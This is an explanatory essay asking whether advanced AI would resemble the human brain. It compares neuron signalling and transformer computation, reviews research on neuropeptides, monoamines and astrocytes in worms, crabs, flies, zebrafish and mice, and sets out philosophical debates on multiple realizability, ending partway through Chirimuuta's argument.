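# Would advanced AI resemble the human brain?

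## What is compared when AI is set beside a brain?

The human brain is a network of about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, that signal to one another with electricity and chemicals. Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Their first designers took the idea from neuroscience, and shared terms such as "neuron", "learning" and "attention" make the two sound closely related. Neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about whether a much more capable AI would have to work like a brain, or would come to resemble one anyway.

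If general intelligence requires the brain's way of working, neuroscientists can predict some features of a superintelligence (a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) before anyone builds one. They could predict roughly how fast it could think, how much energy it would need, and perhaps what goals it would have. If intelligence can arise in quite different ways, the brain is a poor guide, and forecasts based on it could be badly wrong in either direction.

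Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, reports the argument that evolution found the best way to create intelligence, and that the most biologically inspired models have also performed best. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* disagrees, arguing that many of the advances behind AI's recent success owed little to neuroscience. *More than MACs* (2025) raises the possibility that artificial systems might converge on biological principles without copying them, because they too have to process natural information efficiently. The question is hard to answer partly because "like a brain" has several meanings, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how each kind of network works.

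### How a neuron signals

A neuron has branches that receive signals (dendrites), a cell body, and an output fibre (the axon). It meets other neurons at synapses, most of which contain a gap less than 50 nanometres wide. StatPearls (2025), a medical reference work, describes how neurons signal to each other. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the cell combines them. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down the axon. At the end of the axon, the spike opens channels that let calcium in. The calcium causes packets of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, to fuse with the membrane and release their contents into the gap. The transmitter diffuses across and binds to receptors on the next cell. The signal takes about 0.5 to 1 millisecond to cross. Enzymes then destroy the transmitter, cells take it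 back up, or it diffuses away.

A transmitter's effect depends on the receptor it binds to. Some receptors are ion channels. When the transmitter binds, a pore opens, charged atoms flow through, and the voltage changes within milliseconds. Other receptors have no pore and act through a longer series of steps, which Michigan State University's *Neurotransmitter Identification and Action* describes. The receptor activates a protein inside the cell, which can switch on an enzyme. The enzyme makes many copies of a small messenger molecule, which activates further enzymes that open channels, modify proteins or turn genes on. Each step takes time and can multiply the effect. GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, can act either way because it has receptors of both types, as Tsuboi, Nagai and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neuromodulator regulation and emotions*. Neuromodulators such as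 dopamine and serotonin, which change how neurons respond or learn, mostly act through the slower type.

Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, have their own signals. The timings in the table below come from Zhang, Monteggia and Kavalali (2025), *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*, for the two receptor types, and from Merighi, Sbriz and Lossi (2026), *Chemical multiplexing in the nervous system*, for neuropeptides.

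| Signal | Typical speed | Typical reach |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter acting on ion channels | A few milliseconds or less | One synapse |
| Transmitter or neuromodulator acting through internal chemical cascades | Seconds to minutes, sometimes hours | Micrometres to millimetres |
| Neuropeptides | Seconds to minutes; hours where they alter gene activity | Under a micrometre to perhaps millimetres; poorly known |
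| Glia, chiefly the star-shaped cells called astrocytes | Seconds or more | One synapse, up to waves across many astrocytes |
| Hormones | Seconds to days, depending on the hormone | The whole body, through the blood |
| Gene expression | Minutes for the first genes, hours for later ones | One cell, with effects on its synapses |

The signals differ enormously in pace, since a day contains 86 million milliseconds. How far the chemical signals spread is less settled than how fast they act. Neuroscientists long assumed that neuromodulators spread widely through the fluid between cells, and *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* notes that the fibres releasing a neuropeptide often lie millimetres from its receptors. But in *Optical insights into spatial precision and release heterogeneity of neuromodulatory transmission*, Zheng, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used fluorescent sensors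 to watch serotonin leave single release sites in rodent brain slices and cultured human neurons. The signal had a length constant of about 0.7 micrometres, the distance over which it fell to roughly a third of its strength. For oxytocin, a neuropeptide, the figure was about 0.75. These experiments used short bursts of electrical stimulation in tissue outside the body, so the signals may spread further during sustained release in a living animal. Still, chemical signals only tend to be slow and diffuse. Zhang and colleagues cite dopamine bursts that last about 100 milliseconds and cover less than 5 micrometres.

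Glia have a wide reach because they touch many synapses. *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* reports that a single astrocyte can touch more than a million, and *The emerging role of astrocytes in spatial cognition, action and Alzheimer’s disease* gives the width of its territory as 100 to 120 micrometres. Gene expression stays inside the cell but can change a lot there. *Temporally specific gene expression and chromatin remodeling programs* found that in cultured rat neurons, one hour of stimulation changed the activity of 207 genes and four hours changed 1,680.

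### How a transformer computes

The artificial neuron began as a drastic simplification of the biological one. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts. In their model a cell fires if enough of its inputs are on, and a network of such cells can do simple calculations with true and false statements. The science historian Matthew Cobb told the magazine that the framework is "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. He gave the example of a maggot neuron that fires faster the more the body stretches, so its firing rate conveys an amount, not just a yes or no. The idea was more successful in engineering. John von Neumann cited only McCulloch and Pitts in his 1945 outline of the digital computer, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958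 learned by adjusting a weight on each connection.

A unit in a modern network follows much the same plan. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple curve *f*:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant offset. The outputs, called activations, change with every new input, while the weights hold what the network has learned.

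The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the design behind most large language models, combines such units with an operation called attention. The program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers, with a marker for its position. In every layer, each position multiplies its current vector by learned weights to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. How much position i draws on position j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

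share of j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and in a model that writes text the sum runs over position i and all earlier positions. The network mixes the values in these proportions for position i, and ordinary units process the result. After many such layers, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats.

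Little of a transformer's design looks biological. The Transmitter points out that attention multiplies two sets of activations together, which is awkward to build from neurons, since they more naturally multiply activity by connection strength. A basic transformer also lacks the internal loops that brain circuits use to keep recent events active and track time. Its working memory is the growing text that it processes again at each step.

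Training starts from random weights. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and the program computes a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Backpropagation then works from the output back towards the input, applying the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces it:

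w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η is small, and the procedure repeats over a huge amount of text. Developers usually adjust the weights further with worked examples and rewards. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made backpropagation influential in 1986, but according to Quanta Magazine, the idea did not come directly from neuroscience.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A user's message changes the model's activations but not its weights, so whatever the model picks up in a conversation lasts only as long as the text remains in its input, unless developers store it elsewhere or train the model again. *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* (Musser, 2024) lists the lack of open-ended learning after training among the shortcomings of language models. Brains have no such division between training and use, since their synapses keep changing while they work.

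### Six kinds of resemblance

An AI system could be brain-like in at least six ways, and it may have some of them without the others.

The simplest thing to compare is *material*, which is living cells in a brain and silicon in a computer. A machine made of living neurons would have their speeds, their need for oxygen and sugar, and the energy efficiency of the brain, which runs on about 20 watts. *Low-level mechanism* is how the smallest parts work, which for a brain means spikes, receptors and the other signals in the table. A machine can share this mechanism without sharing the material, because a chip can imitate spikes and a program can include a number that does the job of a chemical. Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University told Quanta Magazine that brain-inspired computing needs no actual chemistry for this reason.

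Current networks work very differently from the brain. In *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience*, Papo and Buldú (2025) observe that modellers often treat a neuron as a point that sums its inputs, although the branches of a single cortical cell can act as separate non-linear units. Network models also tend to omit glia and the time that signals take to travel. Quanta Magazine reports that a deep network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron, but this doesn't show that intelligence needs the extra detail.

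*Large-scale architecture* means which parts a system has and how they connect. A brain has many specialised regions with extensive connections in both directions, and in almost every area of the cortex, a substantial share of the output returns to that area. A transformer is mostly a stack of layers with the same design. The *learning algorithm* is the rule that changes the connections. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) contrasts backpropagation with the self-organisation and synaptic change of living networks, and adds that evolution gives an animal a kind of pre-training before it has any experience.

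*Internal representations* are the patterns of activity by which a system encodes things such as a face or the meaning of a word. The last comparison is of *behaviour and motives*, meaning what the system does and what it is trying to bring about. A model can resemble a person in behaviour but not in motives, for example by writing as a frightened person would without having anything that works like fear.

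Behaviour is also weak evidence about what goes on inside, because two systems may reach the same answers by different procedures. The cognitive scientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) applies this distinction to human thought. Psychologists have often taken rule-like behaviour as a sign that the mind manipulates symbols by rules, but neural networks trained on language, code and mathematics now behave in similar ways using weights and activations.

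Much of the argument over copying the brain is about which of these resemblances to aim for. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports one view that the brain is needlessly complex and that engineers should imitate only its high-level functions, such as reasoning. The neuroscientist Randal Koene objects that nobody knows how to extract those functions by observing them. He compares the attempt to reverse-engineering a computer chip by watching five hand-picked programs run on it. His objection is strong against copying high-level functions from the brain, but much weaker against training a network on data and letting it find its own procedure, which is how developers build language models.

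Research on vision shows that a network can resemble a brain in some of the six respects but not others. Engineers trained artificial networks to recognise images, and researchers compared the networks' activations with recordings from the brains of monkeys that saw the same pictures. An article in The Transmitter describes the method, in which researchers work out a relation between the artificial and real activity on part of the data, then test it on the rest. The networks predicted the neurons' responses, although nothing in their training required them to process images as a brain does. Network and monkey therefore have similar representations. They differ in material and learning algorithm, and the network has none of the monkey's hunger or fear. Their architectures are partly alike, because many image networks have a layered design that engineers adapted from David Hubel and Torsten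 Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex.

The researchers fitted the relation between the network's activity and that of the neurons, so the match in representations shows that the network carries much of the information needed to predict the neurons' activity. It does not show whether any single unit has the same function as any single cell.

A system can also share the brain's material but little else. Mattia Gazzola's team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign attaches living neurons to artificial components, hoping to improve how computers process information. The neurons fire spikes and release transmitters much as they would in an animal, so a neuroscientist could say a fair amount about how fast they work and what they need to stay alive. But how the team connects and trains the combined device determines what it would be good at and whether it would pursue anything.

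## What do slow chemical signals do in a brain?

Anyone trying to copy a brain's architecture would probably begin with its connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. Biologists have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986. Researchers have used it to work out how some of the worm's circuits turn sensation into movement, so Gomez-Marin (2021) is too harsh when he argues, in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, that it has taught biologists virtually nothing about how the worm behaves. But he is right that a single circuit can do several different things, and often a chemical determines which.

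### One circuit, several rhythms

The classic case is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters that Eve Marder and other physiologists have studied for decades. It drives two rhythms of the stomach muscles. The pyloric rhythm pumps and filters food, and the slower gastric mill rhythm grinds it with teeth inside the stomach. Both rhythms depend on neuromodulators as well as wiring. *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (Diao, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) describes how a single neuron, MCN1, can change both rhythms together.

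Mechanical sensors in the stomach activate MCN1, a neuron that sends its fibre into the ganglion. MCN1 releases two neuropeptides, proctolin and CabTRP, which switch on the same electrical current in different sets of cells. Proctolin mainly excites the pyloric circuit and can start it when it is silent. CabTRP acts on pyloric neurons and on a key neuron of the gastric mill circuit, and the grinding rhythm requires CabTRP. These effects need no new synapses, so a biologist with a perfect wiring diagram would still have to know which peptides were present, and which cells responded to them, to say what the stomach was doing.

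Diao and colleagues think the research on small circuits counts against the idea that each chemical triggers its own behaviour. Physiologists have found a huge amount of modulation in these circuits and often can't say what use it is to the animal.

Experiments on fruit flies by Diao and colleagues show that chemicals can put a series of movements in order. A developing fly sheds its old cuticle in three phases, and an injection of one hormone can set off all three. The hormone acts on neurons that release two more signals, CCAP and bursicon. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the fly kept up the rolling contractions of the first phase for longer than usual and never reached the second. When they switched the neurons on for one minute, the fly stopped rolling, began the side-to-side swinging that normally follows, and completed the sequence. They also traced which cells had receptors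 for each signal, and used these chemical links to sort the network into layers that receive the hormone, generate the rhythm and drive the muscles.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether the wiring explains most of what happens in a worm's brain from second to second. The researchers bred worms whose neurons become active under a beam of light and glow as their calcium rises, a sign of activity. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated one neuron in the head and watched the others, in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 pairs (6%) passed a strict statistical test for being functionally connected, which means that stimulating one neuron reliably changes the activity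 of the other, either directly or through cells in between.

The team then built a computer model from the connectome. It took the strength of each connection from the anatomy, estimated from gene activity whether the connection excites or inhibits, and let a simulated signal spread along every path. Where the model predicted a large response, the real response did tend to be larger. But the overall fit was poor. Randi and colleagues scored it with a standard measure:

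R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² ÷ Σ(measured − average)²

A perfect prediction scores 1. Guessing the average response for every pair scores 0, and the anatomical model scored below 0.

Chemistry outside the synapses is only one possible reason for this. A connectome does not record how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits, and gene activity can mislead. For instance, one of the worm's sensory neurons is equipped to inhibit its partner with glutamate but excites it with a peptide. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs of the model's connections to the measurements, without adding any connections that were not in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but remained poor.

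They also repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31*. These worms have trouble releasing the packets that carry neuropeptides and monoamines (the chemical family that includes dopamine and serotonin). Much of this release is extrasynaptic, meaning the molecules diffuse through the fluid between cells instead of crossing a synapse. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the anatomy better than those of ordinary worms, though still not well. These chemical signals therefore explain part of the mismatch between anatomy and responses in ordinary worms. The rest could come from faulty assumptions in the model, learning, or differences in the worms' internal state.

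The clearest evidence for extrasynaptic signals comes from a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. When the researchers stimulated it, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the anatomical model predicted no response. In the mutants, these responses shrank or vanished. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them rely on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

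Randi and colleagues then searched for pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in ordinary worms but reliably lacked one in the mutants. They found 53 pairs, which are candidates for purely extrasynaptic communication. These signals travelled about as fast as the others, and some arrived in less than a second. In a worm, then, a neuropeptide can act much like an ordinary transmitter, in addition to its better-known role of changing how excitable neurons are over longer periods.

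The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers held the worms still, and the genetic changes had made them sluggish and may also have altered their signalling. When free, these worms moved at an average of 0.03 millimetres per second or less, against 0.15 for normal worms. But the measured map predicted spontaneous activity in other worms that lacked the light-sensitive genes better than the anatomy did.

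### Mapping the signals that leave no wires

Randi and colleagues could detect a chemical signal only if it changed another neuron's activity within half a minute. Many chemical signals instead change how a neuron later responds to other inputs. To include these signals, other researchers have mapped which neurons are equipped to signal to each other.

*The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps which of the worm's neurons release monoamines and which have receptors for them. Only 18 of the 302 neurons release a monoamine, but as many as 251 have a receptor for one. For example, two neurons release tyramine and 114 have receptors for it, but only seven of those 114 receive a synapse from either of the two. Across all the monoamines, 96% of the links are between neurons with no direct wired connection. A few cells can therefore broadcast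 information that matters to the whole animal, such as whether there is food, to most of the nervous system.

Neuropeptides form a very different network. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) inferred it from laboratory tests, gene activity and anatomy. They kept 92 pairs of peptide and receptor that react at low concentrations, out of more than 55,000 combinations tested. They then drew a link from one neuron to another if gene activity showed that the first makes a peptide and the second makes the matching receptor, and anatomy showed that their fibres run close enough together.

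The researchers relied partly on judgement to decide how close a neuron must be to a peptide's source for the peptide to reach it. They ruled out requiring direct contact because 21 of the 23 receptors they checked appeared in at least one neuron that touches no cell making the right peptide. They built one map in which peptides act only within a bundle of fibres, and another in which they act anywhere within the same region of the body, such as the head.

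With 302 neurons, there are 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible one-way links. The table gives the share of these links that Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues found in each network. It also gives the size of the core, a group of well-connected neurons that link to one another more than chance would predict.

| Network in the worm | Share of possible links | Neurons in the core |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% | 11 |
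| Monoamines | 2.4% | Fewer than 20 |
| Neuropeptides, within a bundle | 34% | 156 |
| Neuropeptides, within a body region | 44% | 166 |

Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both a synapse and a peptide link. That is about 5% of the pairs with a peptide link on the more cautious map, a small share largely because there are so many peptide links. The worm has only about 2,300 synaptic connections between neurons, so roughly two thirds of them also have a peptide link. Peptides therefore seem to connect a great many neurons that have no synapse between them, and also to add another channel alongside existing synapses.

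A pair of neurons called CAN shows how much a synaptic map can miss. They have no chemical synapses, so they barely appear in the wiring diagram, yet the worm dies if researchers destroy them. The peptide map shows them exchanging signals with much of the nervous system.

Researchers inferred all these peptide links from gene activity, and nobody watched a peptide cross from one cell to the other. A neuron may make a peptide but seldom release it, or too little may arrive to have any effect. The map may also be missing links, because biologists have yet to find the peptides that activate some of the receptors. The measurements by Randi and colleagues offer a partial check. Most of their 53 candidate pairs have a matching peptide and receptor, but this is modest support because a third or more of all pairs would match anyway. Only 6% of the pairs they tested were functionally connected by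 any route, so most of the inferred peptide links evidently do not produce a quick and reliable response. They may act more slowly, only in certain conditions, or not at all.

### Noradrenaline and the astrocytes

These maps also leave out every cell that is not a neuron. Astrocytes, which wrap around synapses, were long thought of as support cells. In 1989, graduate student Steve Finkbeiner added glutamate to a dish of brain cells and saw waves of calcium pass from one astrocyte to the next, according to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026). Neuroscientists argued for decades afterward about whether such waves affect neurons. In May 2025, *Science* published three papers on the question together. All three had appeared as preprints the year before, and they concern noradrenaline, a neuromodulator that brains release during arousal,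 or its counterparts in insects.

In *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) studied how young zebrafish give up. They held each fish in gel with its tail free and projected moving stripes beneath it, which made the fish swim to keep its place. At first, the stripes responded to the fish's swimming as the scene below would in open water. Then the researchers removed this feedback, so swimming had no effect on the stripes. The fish swam harder for a while and then stopped for tens of seconds.

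Noradrenaline neurons drive both reactions through different pathways. The burst of effort depends on one class of noradrenaline receptor and does not seem to need the astroglia, the fish's equivalent of astrocytes. Giving up takes longer because it involves more steps. Noradrenaline raises the calcium inside the astroglia, which then release ATP, a molecule that also carries energy inside cells. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which excites neurons in the hindbrain that suppress swimming.

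Chen and colleagues interfered with this chain at almost every link. When they blocked the relevant receptor, the fish still swam harder but spent much less time passive. Astroglia engineered to pump out their calcium released less ATP, and fish with these cells also gave up for shorter periods. Blocking an enzyme that helps make adenosine reduced passivity, and so did caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors. Extra ATP made the fish stop sooner. Some of these methods are imprecise, since caffeine has other effects and the researchers artificially activated astroglia across large areas of the brain. But the results are all consistent with this chain and would be hard to explain without the astroglia.

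*Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar chain in slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Noradrenaline weakens synapses there by acting on astrocytes, not on neurons as most neuroscientists had assumed. When the researchers deleted the gene for the relevant receptor from astrocytes, using a virus that reached about three quarters of them, noradrenaline no longer weakened the synapses. Deleting the gene from neurons, with a virus that reached almost nine in ten of them, made no difference. The final messenger was again adenosine, which here makes the sending neuron less likely to release its transmitter. When the researchers used light to make the brain's own noradrenaline fibres release the chemical, the synapses began to weaken within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going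 off.

This is strong evidence about one effect of noradrenaline, in one region, in tissue outside the body. It doesn't show that noradrenaline always works through astrocytes, and the burst of effort in the zebrafish suggests otherwise. Lefton and colleagues call for researchers to re-examine its other effects, such as how it changes the excitability of neurons.

*Adrenergic signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2024) examines which chemicals astrocytes react to in fruit fly larvae. The team blocked the neurons' activity with a toxin and applied one chemical at a time. The astrocytes reacted to tyramine and octopamine, the insect counterparts of noradrenaline, but ignored dopamine, glutamate, acetylcholine and GABA. About three minutes after a dose of tyramine, they reacted to all four. In the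 case of dopamine, the team found that this happens because tyramine lowers the level of a messenger molecule inside the astrocyte, which keeps more dopamine receptors on the cell's surface.

This gate can reverse what a signal does. Dopamine normally quietened the larva's dopamine-releasing neurons. When a drug kept the receptors on the surface, dopamine excited the same neurons, but not if the astrocytes lacked the receptor. Larvae without the receptor in their astrocytes also took longer to right themselves when rolled onto their backs, though they crawled normally. In cultured rat astrocytes, noradrenaline likewise enabled a response to a dose of dopamine too weak to work alone. Guttenplan and colleagues aren't sure whether the mammalian version is a true on-off gate or just increases sensitivity.

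Marc Freeman, who led the fly research, told Quanta Magazine that neurons can show "dramatic changes in firing patterns" with no change in how they connect. Studies of the stomatogastric ganglion had already shown this for neurons alone. The astrocyte experiments show that even a full list of a brain's neurons, synapses and neuronal receptors would leave out some of the cells that determine how a circuit behaves.

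### How much of this applies to humans?

*C. elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its small size may make it a special case. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a peptide that takes one second to spread 20 micrometres needs almost three days to spread a centimetre. Randi and colleagues themselves suggest that diffusion may suit a tiny animal unusually well, and that larger brains may limit the speed, strength or reach of peptide signals. Their finding that peptides can stand in for ordinary transmitters is therefore the one least likely to hold across a human brain.

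Large brains avoid relying on long-distance diffusion by releasing the chemical close to where it acts. *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation* (Wahis and Holt, 2021) describes how the brain's main noradrenaline neurons sit in a few small clusters but send fibres throughout the brain, with swellings along them that release the chemical. An electrical spike travels the centimetres along the fibre, and the chemical only has to diffuse across the last short stretch. A human brain can therefore send a chemical signal widely within seconds, although the chemical from a single release may not travel far.

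The slower, state-changing role of these chemicals is easier to extend to mammals. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues note that most if not all neurons in the mouse cortex make several neuropeptides and several peptide receptors, and that humans have about as many genes for such receptors as the worm does. American regulators have approved 50 drugs that act on these receptors, including an insomnia treatment that blocks the peptide orexin. Diao and colleagues cite research on two closely related vole species, one monogamous and one not, that traced the difference in mating to where the brain has receptors for the peptide vasopressin.

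The case for astrocytes rests mainly on evolution. Flies, fish and mice are only distantly related, yet in all three, noradrenaline or its counterpart acts on astrocytes or their equivalents, and adenosine then carries the signal to neurons. It would therefore be surprising if humans were an exception. But the decisive experiments involved altering genes in one type of cell or cutting up living brain tissue, so the evidence about healthy people is indirect.

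### Computing, setting the state and keeping cells alive

A machine might need only some of what these chemicals do, so it helps to separate their effects into three roles.

*Keeping cells alive* is the role least obviously connected to thought. Glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, poisons neurons if it builds up. According to *Astrocytic timekeepers and their influence on brain waste clearance in Alzheimer's disease*, astrocytes carry out 80 to 90% of the brain's glutamate uptake. They also absorb the potassium that active neurons release, and they store fuel and supply neurons with lactate for energy. A brain would soon fail without this work, but a computer chip doesn't need it because it has no cells.

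A chemical *sets the state* when it changes how a circuit will respond to its inputs. For example, the crab's peptides change the rhythm of its stomach, and tyramine makes a fly's astrocytes sensitive to dopamine. Such signals can be useful even when they are slow and widespread, because hunger, sleep and alarm concern the whole animal and last much longer than a spike. Neuroscientist Stephen Smith, in whose laboratory Finkbeiner saw the calcium waves, told Quanta Magazine that no neural circuit would work at all without continual adjustment by neuromodulators. Activity would die away or erupt into seizures.

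In other cases the chemistry is part of the *computing*, because it carries or combines the particular information that determines what happens next. When RID releases a peptide and another neuron responds within seconds, the peptide carries a message much as a synapse would. The zebrafish's astroglia keep a running total. Their calcium builds up with each failed attempt, and when there is enough of it, the fish stops trying. A programmer could write a running total with a threshold in a few lines of code, but the fish stores its total as calcium inside cells that no connectome includes.

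These roles describe a molecule's effects, so one molecule can have several. Noradrenaline, for example, changes an animal's state. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes how it also makes astrocytes in the hippocampus release lactate, which feeds neurons while they form memories. Similarly, ATP carries energy inside a cell and acts as a signal outside it.

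Experiments can sometimes distinguish the effects of a signal from those of an energy shortage. Low oxygen changes activity throughout a zebrafish's brain, possibly because the cells are short of energy or because some signal puts the brain into a different state. In *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, researchers destroyed a group of noradrenaline neurons with a laser and compared the fish's response to low oxygen before and after. The fast changes in activity almost disappeared, so most of them had depended on the signal from these neurons. Some of the slow changes remained, possibly because a lack of oxygen affects the cells' metabolism directly.

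## Does intelligence depend on the brain's chemistry?

If the brain's chemicals help it compute as well as keep its cells alive, an AI built without them may lack part of what makes the brain intelligent, though engineers might be able to substitute something else. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how much of the brain's biology could be replaced in this way. Rosa Cao and Mazviita Chirimuuta have made the strongest case that not much of it could be, because the brain's functions rely too heavily on the properties of living cells.

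### Minds in more than one material

For about fifty years, most philosophers of mind have accepted multiple realizability, the idea that the same kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees.

Hilary Putnam introduced the idea to oppose the theory that every mental state is a brain state, as water is H₂O. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) argues that if pain is a particular physical and chemical state, then the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of it, and only creatures that can feel pain could ever be in it. The same must hold for every other mental state. The theory would be false if, for example, hunger had a different chemistry in mammals and octopuses,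 and Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some mental state does differ in this way. He admitted that mammals and octopuses could have evolved the same brain states independently, since they evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which means that its causes and effects make it what it is. He described an organism by a table of probabilities:

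P(next state, action | current state, sensory input)

The table gives the chance of each next state and each action for every combination of a current state and a sensory input. It doesn't specify what the states are made of, so an animal and a machine that fit the same table could both be in pain.

Medium independence is a related but stronger idea. Williams (2025), in *Two senses of medium independence*, traces it to the philosopher John Haugeland, who applied it in 1985 to systems defined entirely by formal rules. Two people could play chess with 32 radio-controlled helicopters on 64 rooftops, and it would be real chess because the rules don't specify what the pieces are. Football is different because changing the size of the field changes the game. Haugeland suggested that brain cells and electronic circuits might likewise be two media for equivalent systems.

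In Gualtiero Piccinini's account, a physical system computes if it follows a rule that doesn't depend on what the things it manipulates are made of, so the process can be described with most of the material details left out. A corkscrew doesn't compute because, although it can have many designs, it must always act on a cork. Piccinini thinks the brain does compute, since the important features of neural spikes are their rate and timing, which silicon can reproduce.

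*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) objects that nobody knows whether spikes carry all the information the brain computes with. If some neurotransmitters carry it too, then part of thinking may not be computation, the brain may not compute in the sense existing mathematical theories describe, or some computations may depend on their medium. The worm neuron RID, which signals to other neurons with peptides, is a plausible case of a chemical carrying information. But the receiving cell may respond only to which peptide arrives and how much. A program can store those as a label and a number, so the information need not depend on the chemical that carries it in the brain.

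Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suspect that philosophers accept multiple realizability so readily because they compare the mind to software, which runs on many kinds of machine. They point out that this comparison proves little, since one can also describe a stomach as a function that turns undigested food into digested food, and that doesn't make it a computer. Finding out whether another material could do what the brain does therefore requires biology and engineering rather than a definition of computation.

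### What would a replacement have to do?

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, agrees with Putnam that function is what makes something a mental state, but disagrees about how many materials could perform a brain's functions. Philosophers often imagine replacing someone's neurons one by one with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. This is easy to picture if neurons only receive and send spikes, but Cao includes much more in a neuron's function. Neurons have many chemical sensors, respond to diffusing molecules such as nitric oxide, and exchange signals with glia. They also change their own future responses, so a chip that initially gave the right outputs could still go wrong later. The chip would have to do all this at the right speed, because behaviour depends on timing.

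The brain's energy supply makes the substitution even harder. ATP is a signal as well as a fuel, and it breaks down into adenosine, which neurons respond to. A chip powered by a battery would lack that adenosine. Guanosine, a similar molecule, also acts on neurons, but only some of its effects are the same as adenosine's. Evolution tends to produce this kind of entanglement. *Is the mind a program* argues that new mechanisms evolve by making use of existing processes, not as separate modules.

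Cao uses the brain's colour to show how function can limit the choice of material. Being pinkish grey has no function in a brain, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. In the same way, living cells might be the only materials that meet all of the brain's requirements together, even if being made of cells isn't itself one of those requirements.

An experiment on ferrets gives this view a little support. Researchers redirected the animals' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. Some philosophers took this as proof that different tissue can do the same job. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sceptics reply that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ferrets and that their hearing area had developed some of the anatomy of a visual area. Seeing may therefore require a particular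 kind of structure, but the experiment can't show that it requires particular chemistry, because both areas are made of living neurons.

Cao's argument is most convincing about replacing parts of a living brain, where each chip has to work with the cells around it. A designer who builds a whole machine from scratch has more freedom. If no part of the machine responds to adenosine, no part needs to produce it, and the designer can replace the molecule, its receptor and the reactions inside the cell with one simpler mechanism that has the same overall effect. But there may be too many such effects, interacting in too many ways, for a designer to simplify. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computing, and that simulating the brain's chemistry might be physically impossible in the time and space available.

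### Chirimuuta's argument from economy

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, develops this concern about cost into a general argument. She sets aside what a computer could do with unlimited resources and asks what people could feasibly build. In her terms, a system's functioning is practically medium independent if it meets two conditions:

1. The system has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon in place of living cells.
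2. The description is rich enough to account for all of the system's known functional capacities.

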